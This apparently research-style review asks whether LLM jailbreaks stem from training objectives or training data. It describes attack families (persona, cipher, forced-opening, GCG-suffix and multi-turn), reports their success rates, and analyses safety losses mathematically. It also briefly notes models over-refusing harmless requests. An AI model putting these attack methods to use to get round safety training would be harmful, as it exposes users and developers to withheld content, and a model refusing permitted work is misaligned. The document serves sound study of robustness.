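# Is Jailbreak Susceptibility a Property of the Training Objective or of the Data?

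## Background: jailbreaks, safety training and the two suspected causes

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained it to withhold. The ability to produce that content comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up knowledge such as how malware and fraud work. Safety training, a much shorter stage that follows, teaches the model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. A jailbreak bypasses this learned behavior without changing the model's underlying ability.

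Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks keep working, and they suspect two main causes. One is the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, including its weights, penalties and constraints. The other is the training data, especially how much of the range of inputs met in use the examples cover. A developer who blames the objective will redesign the loss, while one who blames the data will collect or generate more examples.

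### Kinds of attack

An attacker usually rewrites a request that the model refuses. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a successful jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which changing the request's surface form changes the model's answer even though the harmful intent stays the same.

Persona and framing attacks put the request inside a role or a story. For example, they ask the model to answer as an amoral character or within a game that makes the request look less risky. Role play is among the most used techniques, according to the taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025). Translation and encoding attacks put the request in a cipher, in code, or in a language other than English, and the model decodes and answers it.

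In a forced-opening attack, the attacker gets the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, or forbids the phrases that usually begin refusals. Anyone who has the model's weights can write the opening into the reply directly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies hosting chat models do not let users write into the model's turn. Attackers using those models have to ask for the opening instead.

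Some jailbreaks are strings optimised by a search algorithm. The best known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix, often gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long context with demonstrations. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that its success rises with the number of demonstrations. Multi-turn attacks spread the harmful aim over a conversation. *SoK* (2026) models them as a loop in which the attacker adapts each query until a judge's score passes a threshold or the turns run out.

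The defence *TERM* (November 2026) still faces persona prompts, ciphers and optimised suffixes that researchers published in 2023 and 2024.

### From pretraining to refusal

OpenAI set out what became the usual order of training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using a model named InstructGPT. After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses. Its loss is

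$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response to imitate, $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $D$ is the set of examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with weights $\theta$. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum over ordinary text. SFT becomes safety training only because the response $y$ is a refusal when $x$ is harmful. The sum covers replies that open harmfully and then switch to refusing only if somebody puts such replies into $D$. Their absence is relevant to shallow alignment, in which safety training changes behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply.

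Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, learns to score the preferred response $y_w$ above the rejected one $y_l$ by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model then trains to earn a high score:

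$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The responses $y$ now come from the model being trained. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen earlier version, normally the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

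A model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The KL term keeps the model near text on which the scores are reliable, a purpose that has little to do with jailbreaks. InstructGPT's objective also had the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, which rewards the model, with strength $\gamma$, for still predicting pretraining text well. OpenAI added it to undo losses on public language benchmarks. Some later training runs drop the KL term. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), small models learning mathematics did about as well with a KL coefficient of 0 as with the default of 0.001.

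Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective, for a reward $r$, has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They solve this for $r$ and put the result into the preference model above. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. With $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response, what remains is a loss on the language model alone:

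$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the update is stronger the more wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. The KL term remains in the ratios to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. RLHF scores the responses the model writes during training, while DPO scores only the responses in the dataset, so switching from one to the other changes both the objective and the text it is applied to.

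### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure jailbreak susceptibility by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The ASR depends on the model, but just as much on the attack, the number of tries, and the person or program that decides what counts as harmful.

Allowing more attempts raises an attack's measured success rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 0.98 at $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the real comparison these numbers come from, in which a new attack scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31 on the same model, but the new attack had 392 sampled responses per request and GCG had one. The paper also reports that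 asking Llama 2 7B Chat the same plain requests with no attack, 50 times each at a high sampling temperature, gave an ASR of 0.83. Many of the requests were mild, which helps explain the figure, but most of the published jailbreaks in the study being checked had scored below 0.6 on that model.

The judge can matter more. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags. The expected ASR is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human votes on 596 responses and found that three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran two specialised classifiers on the same outputs. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%.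 In a blind audit, humans confirmed 14% of the first classifier's flags and 79% of the second's.

So an experiment that compares two losses or two datasets has to keep the attack, judge and number of tries the same. Even that may not be enough, because the judge's error rates can differ between the two models if one writes longer or odder replies. A model can also get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so careful studies report over-refusal too, which is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

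### How the question arose

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the dispute its vocabulary. They proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

Their term "competing objectives" refers to a conflict within the training. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. With a forced opening, for example, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. That instruction is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. After the phrase, a refusal would be very unlikely in pretraining text, so the model continues into the harmful answer.

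Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does. For example, large models learn from web text to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but safety training probably contains no refusals of requests in Base64. The model understands such a request and answers it because nothing it learned about refusing applies.

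To test the idea, Wei and colleagues used the two principles as recipes. They ran 30 methods, one of them a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had only chat access, and they labelled every output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The main set held 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures before release. These are some of the shares of requests that got an on-topic answer:

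| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (request unchanged) | 3% | 0% |
| Forced agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Best-known persona prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| Any attack that works on the request | 100% | 100% |

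On 317 further requests, which were not examined until the data had been collected, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These percentages describe models from the spring of 2023, which are now several generations old.

Wei and colleagues' argument has remained relevant longer than their numbers. They argued that scale would not fix competing objectives, because the root cause was "likely the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size". Their example was InstructGPT's objective, whose KL and pretraining terms penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, even during safety training. They suggested that a full fix might require bringing human values into pretraining. They thought mismatched generalisation could get worse with scale, since safety training has to cover each new capability. For example,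 GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 requests, while GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied.

The experiments show that the principles generate working attacks. Replacing the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting cut the forced opening's success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%, but with 32 requests, that is a fall from seven successes to two. A more important limitation is that no experiment changed a loss or a dataset. The researchers had no access to either and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Neither account easily explains why no persona attack succeeded on Claude. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, which suggests that data can close a whole family of attacks. However, other families still worked, and under those personas the model also refused a harmless request. InstructGPT is also weaker evidence than it looks.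 OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, even where a request was potentially harmful, so part of the conflict may have come from the human labels, which are data.

Researchers still sort attacks by the two categories, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions where harmful examples exist but are too few to protect against small perturbations. In terms of loss and data, this is also thin coverage. Both suspected causes sometimes appear in one experiment. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety tuning on a few kinds of unfinished prompt left most other kinds more vulnerable, which is a failure of coverage. The tuning also helped more on complete prompts than on the unfinished ones it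 had used, and the paper explains this as a conflict between abrupt refusal and the pretrained habit of continuing text coherently.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Models are still susceptible to jailbreaks, though unevenly. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in eleven hazard categories, first without an attack and then under eleven single-turn attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two systems in a screening round, so the 11.08% rate does not generalize to all harmful requests.

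The increase in unsafe responses under attack varied widely between models. It was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, while three large ones, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These three may be robust, may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and encoding tricks did so only 12% to 15% of the time. The models almost always refused plain requests about violent crime (1.56% unsafe), but the unsafe rate for these requests reached 16.67% under attack.

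The judge's errors are another reason for caution here. On a set of human-labelled responses, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, about twice the share this one reported. The true error in the headline figures is therefore unknown, and the differences between models are more reliable than the absolute rates.

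### What each view predicts

An experiment can separate the effects of the training objective and the data by changing only one of them at a time. A benchmark of finished models cannot separate these effects, because the models differ in objective, data, size and much else.

Suppose a developer keeps every training example and changes only the loss, by weighting some tokens more heavily, changing $\beta$ or replacing the penalty. If the objective causes jailbreak susceptibility, ASR should fall across families of attack, including ones that appear in no example. It should fall most clearly for forced openings and personas, where helpfulness and fluency supposedly outweigh refusal. If the data are the cause, the new loss should barely lower ASR for attacks in encodings or languages missing from the examples, because the training set still contains no refusals in them.

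If a developer keeps the loss the same but trains on a wider range of examples, the data view predicts that jailbreak susceptibility will fall broadly, including for attacks that resemble the new examples without copying them. The objective view predicts that the gains will stay close to the added examples, and that an attacker who combines techniques will still get through.

Another view is that the question is badly posed because the effect of changing the loss or the data depends on the other. A better loss would help only with examples that exercise it, and broader data would help only under a loss that can use them. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs or internal perturbations chosen to make the current model fail, changes both the loss and the data, so its successes alone cannot show which view is right. On any of these views, a fall in ASR is evidence only if over-refusal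 has not risen to match, since a heavier penalty or more refusal examples can lower ASR just by making the model refuse more of everything.

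## The case that the objective is at fault

The central fact for people who blame the objective is that a model can reach a very low training loss and still be easy to jailbreak. Once the loss is low on the training examples, further examples of the same kind also start with a low loss and produce almost no update, so they consider collecting more of them wasted effort. Their case rests on how the objective combines helpfulness with safety, on the fact that it is an average, and on how preference losses such as DPO behave late in training.

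### Helpfulness and safety in one score

Wei and colleagues described competing objectives in words, and the known best solution of the RLHF objective makes the idea more exact. Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score plus $\lambda$ times a safety score. For a harmful request $x$, let $H(x)$ be the extra helpfulness score for complying and $S(x)$ the extra safety score for refusing. If $c$ is a compliant answer and $f$ is a refusal, the best solution satisfies

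$$\log\frac{\pi^*(c\mid x)}{\pi^*(f\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f\mid x)}+\frac{H(x)-\lambda S(x)}{\beta}.$$

A model that maximises its objective perfectly can still be more likely to comply than the reference model, because the developer chooses $\lambda$ once, for all prompts, and the attacker then chooses $x$. With $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0.1$, $H=1$ and $S=2$, the last term is $-10$, which makes the odds of compliance over refusal about 22,000 times lower than in the reference model. If the attacker finds a wording that raises $H$ to 2.5, the last term becomes $+5$, and the odds are about 150 times higher than in the reference model.

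A larger $\lambda$ makes attacks harder, but it also causes over-refusal on borderline requests, where $S$ is only slightly above zero. An attacker can also use a forced opening, which raises the first term on the right (the reference model's tendency to comply), or a disguise, which lowers $S$ by hiding the harm from the reward model. Disguises are weaker evidence against the objective than forced openings, because a reward model trained on more disguised requests might score them correctly.

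Some developers have tried to remove the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that when both vary continuously, a single number can't represent a strict safety-first rule, in which no amount of helpfulness makes up for any loss of safety. For GPT-5, OpenAI used the product of the two as the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as $h\cdot s$, where $h$ is a response's helpfulness score and $s$ is its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s=0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. But a mild violation can still get a higher reward than a safe answer. A fully helpful answer with $s=0.5$ gets 0.5, while a perfectly safe answer with $h=0.4$ gets 0.4.

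OpenAI compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. This gives some support to the view that the objective is at fault, but the method also changed the responses that the model imitated during SFT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Ordinary traffic is also a milder test than a set of jailbreaks.

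Another approach, Safe RLHF, trains a separate cost model $c_\psi$ on judgments of harmfulness. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets it out, the language model maximises helpfulness, minus the usual KL term, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c_\psi(x,y)\big]\le\tau.$$

Helpfulness no longer offsets harm directly. But the constraint limits average harm across prompts, so a model can satisfy it while giving very harmful answers to a few of them.

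### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let $\rho_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$. If $D$ is the distribution of training prompts and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts that an attacker could write, two different measures of risk are

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\rho_\theta(x)\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta)=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\rho_\theta(x).$$

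The usual objectives are averages over $D$, so they can at best keep $R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ low, but an attacker cares about $R_{\mathrm{worst}}$. If $D$ contains a million equally common prompts, and the model always answers one of them harmfully and always answers the rest safely, then $R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is one in a million and $R_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is 1.

This gap matters even when nobody invents a new kind of prompt, because the chance of meeting a high-risk query grows with the number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates that chance with the same formula as an attack's success rate over repeated attempts. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, a test with 100 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while a test with 10,000 has a 63% chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated large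 sets of queries asking for dangerous information and estimated the probability that each would produce a harmful output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The largest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries, regularly enough to extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The test queries came from the same distribution as the larger set and did not adapt to the model's replies, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

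Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model trains on responses it has just written. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a bad response loses probability directly only when the model produces it. As training makes bad responses rarer, the updates against them become rarer too. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad response, 100,000 samples will most likely contain none.

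They showed this in a very small experiment with DistilGPT2, using one prompt and replies of at most two tokens so that they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-scoring responses and adds a loss term that lowers their probability. RePULSe reached a much lower probability of bad outputs, yet the average reward was nearly the same for all the methods.

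In larger tests, on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also seemed to lower the success rate of GCG, but the researchers tried the attack on only ten prompts. It is debatable whether RePULSe counts as a change of objective, because the prompts stay the same but the model trains on responses it would otherwise almost never write.

Some objectives fall between the average and the worst case. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the CVaR of the reward. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution, which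 requires high costs to be no more likely than in a reference model. The CVaR version takes its worst fraction over the responses to each prompt, but a jailbreak attacker changes the prompt. The objective can therefore protect against bad samples on every prompt in $D$ without covering an attack prompt that is missing from $D$.

A developer also cannot simply minimise $R_{\mathrm{worst}}$. Researchers usually limit the problem to prompts close to a natural one, such as all versions of it with a short suffix, and ask whether any harmful case exists among them. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that exact verification remains difficult to scale to modern architectures. The practical substitute is adversarial training, which also changes the data.

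Without such a search, safety training can lower the risk from one attack and raise it from another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B before and after additional safety-focused reinforcement learning, allowing ten attempts per request. Attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded on 98% of requests before the extra training and 75% after it, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The study did not separate the effects of the reward from those of the training prompts, so it does not show which caused the increase.

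### How the DPO gradient fades

DPO belongs to a family of margin losses, which depend only on how far the model separates a preferred response from a rejected one. In the notation already introduced, the margin for a pair is $m=h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$. It starts at zero, when the model equals the reference model. The loss on one pair is $\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and since the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$,

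$$\frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The reference model contributes no gradient, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the weight that the pair still carries. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, write it as a ratio of probabilities and argue that it makes DPO a poor way to teach refusal. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.0067 at a margin of 50. The margin adds up over all the tokens of both responses, so a change of half a unit per token over 100 tokens produces a margin of 50. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ in their experiments, which brings the weight down to 0.0067 at a margin of 10.

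A small weight can be a problem because it means only that the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was under the reference model, not that the model has learned to refuse. Suppose a refusal had a probability of 0.001 before training and still has 0.001 afterwards, while the rejected harmful answer has become $e^{50}$ times less likely. The margin is 50, so the pair now contributes almost nothing to training, although the model would hardly ever give that refusal. The rest of the probability is on responses outside the pair, which may be other refusals or other harmful answers.

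SFT gradients fade as well, a fact that the comparison with DPO can obscure. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that an SFT term pushes up the refusal's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, at a constant rate. The same update also pushes down every response's logit in proportion to its current probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta s_y-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_{y'}\big],$$

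where $s_y$ is the logit of $y$. When the refusal has nearly all the probability, the two terms almost cancel. In the simplest case, a single choice whose logits are themselves the trainable parameters, the net gradient on the refusal's logit is $1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. That is 0.01 for a refusal with probability 0.99 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. SFT therefore slows down when refusal is nearly certain, while DPO can slow down when refusal is still rare.

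A developer can partly correct this defect by using a smaller $\beta$, which keeps the weight high for longer. At $\beta=0.01$ and a margin of 50, the weight is still 0.38. A smaller $\beta$ also shrinks the whole gradient, but a higher learning rate can offset that.

### Why a preferred refusal can become less likely

Fading gradients explain why DPO might fail to raise the probability of refusing. It can also lower it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. After one small training step of size $\eta$, with $C=\eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, those log-probabilities change by approximately

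$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how much the same change to the weights would make both responses more likely. If it is large, making the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely.

| Size of $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
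|---|---|---|
| Below both $\Vert g_w\Vert^2$ and $\Vert g_l\Vert^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\Vert g_w\Vert^2$, below $\Vert g_l\Vert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\Vert g_l\Vert^2$, below $\Vert g_w\Vert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

For example, if $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=4$ and the inner product is 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by $0.5C$ and that of the rejected response falls by $2.5C$. The margin grows by $2C$, so the loss falls as intended, even though the preferred response becomes less likely.

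Yuan and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO to summarise text, and the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell together. They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When each response was just a one-word label, positive or negative, the preferred response became more likely. When the same extra words followed both labels, the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. None of these experiments involved refusal. A refusal and a harmful answer usually share few words, so entanglement might seem unimportant for safety training.

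Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a common situation in which it does matter. They took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, and marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one. DPO lowered its loss as intended, but the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. They measured these rates on the training prompts, without any jailbreak, and had not trained the models to preserve helpfulness.

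The remedies make it less clear that the loss is to blame. Changing the objective by adding an SFT term on the preferred response prevented the drop, and in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) a similar term largely suppressed the decline in preferred responses. But Razin and colleagues also prevented the drop with plain DPO by changing the data. They either kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike in the model's internal representations or used a separate set of human-labelled responses. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. A margin loss is dangerous when the two responses in a pair are too similar, and a developer can fix either the loss or the pairs.

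Results from a complete training pipeline point in the same direction, with less control. Ehghaghi's team attacked the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after each stage of its training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check. These are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten attempts:

| Stage | GCG | Iterative rewriting | Templates such as personas and Base64 |
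|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after SFT, and the stage with a margin loss made it easier to jailbreak, as the objective view predicts. However, each stage also has its own training examples, and a DPO stage whose pairs mostly concern general quality could weaken refusal for reasons unrelated to the form of the loss.

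### Prompts outside the training set

The main objection to this whole case is that its mathematics describes prompts in the training set, while most jailbreaks are not in that set. The DPO weight and the entanglement equations apply to pairs that the developer supplied, so they don't directly describe how a model handles a request in a cipher that appears in none of those pairs.

The averaging argument is open to the same objection. If a model could be safe on every prompt at once, and $D$ gave every possible prompt some weight, then an average risk of exactly zero would force the worst-case risk to zero as well. So if the average risk were zero and the worst-case risk were not, the unsafe prompts would have to be ones that $D$ leaves out, which is a failure of coverage. But real training never reaches zero, and a model may have to compromise between prompts, so the averaging argument keeps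 some force, though less than it first seems to have.

Even an explanation of jailbreaks that faults the reward depends on the data. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute jailbreaks to prompts on which the reward ranks a harmful response above a harmless one. They measure this with the same log-ratio margin that DPO uses, evaluated on the attacked prompt. A margin near or below zero means that the reward barely favors the harmless response, or favors the harmful one. They attribute faulty rewards to two problems with the training examples: noisy human preferences and prompts that the data do not cover.

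In reply to the objection, the loss also shapes what the model does on prompts it never saw. Many possible models fit a finite set of examples well, and the loss helps determine which of them training reaches. Suppose two models refuse a plain harmful request with log-odds of 8 and 3 in favour of refusing. They look similar in an ordinary test because their refusal probabilities are 99.97% and 95%. If a jailbreak lowers the log-odds by 5 in each, the first model still refuses 95% of the time, but the second refuses only 12% of the time. A loss that stops raising the log-odds early leaves a smaller margin against such an attack. Real attacks may not shift two models equally, so the calculation shows how the loss could matter on unseen prompts but doesn't prove that it does.

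Some direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' analysis of DPO, which measured how likely refusal tokens were after a reply had begun harmfully. They were less likely after DPO than in the original model, a weakness exploited by jailbreaks that force the opening of a reply. *Objective Matters* (2026) tests prompts less similar to the training prompts. It applies the same five jailbreaks, including a persona and a translation task, to models fine-tuned with different objectives, and concludes that the choice of objective shapes safety and robustness.

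However, the loss alone does not determine how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports differences even between models with the same training, including runs that differ in the random seed of post-training. Behavior outside the training examples depends partly on chance, so researchers who train one model per loss can mistake a lucky seed for a better objective.

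## The case that the data are at fault

A prompt missing from the training set $D$ contributes nothing to the loss. People who blame the data conclude from this that a model learns to refuse the kinds of harmful request its developers showed it, and that a jailbreak is a harmful request of some other kind.

Peláez-González and colleagues argue that gaps in the data are unavoidable, because no preference dataset could feasibly cover everything in pretraining text, and gradient descent doesn't always generalise well to unfamiliar inputs. Long conversations are one likely gap. *SoK* points out that most alignment datasets consist mainly of short, single-turn exchanges. In its tests, an optimised single-turn attack never succeeded on o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, though it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six other models. A multi-turn attack on o1-mini succeeded on 53% of requests. This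 fits the view that the data are at fault, but a conversation also gives the attacker more chances to adapt, which would help against any model.

### Poor coverage and poor search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, put the argument in terms of risk. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful response $y$, they define the robust loss as the worst loss that a small change $\delta$ can cause:

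$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The change applies to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is likely to give the harmful response. If $q$ is the distribution of prompts paired with harmful responses in natural language, the population robust risk and the empirical robust risk are

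$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

Both are averages over prompts of a worst case near each prompt. Training can't find that worst case exactly, so it works with $\hat R_{\mathrm{emp}}$, the risk under the changes its search did find, which is never higher than $R_{\mathrm{emp}}$. The risk that matters then splits into three parts:

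$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}=\hat R_{\mathrm{emp}}+\underbrace{\big(R_{\mathrm{emp}}-\hat R_{\mathrm{emp}}\big)}_{\text{poor search}}+\underbrace{\big(R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{emp}}\big)}_{\text{poor coverage}}.$$

Suppose training ends with a measured risk of 0.05, a perfect search would have found a risk of 0.15, and the risk over natural prompts is 0.60. Poor search accounts for 0.10 of the total and poor coverage for 0.45. A better attack algorithm during training could address only the 0.10.

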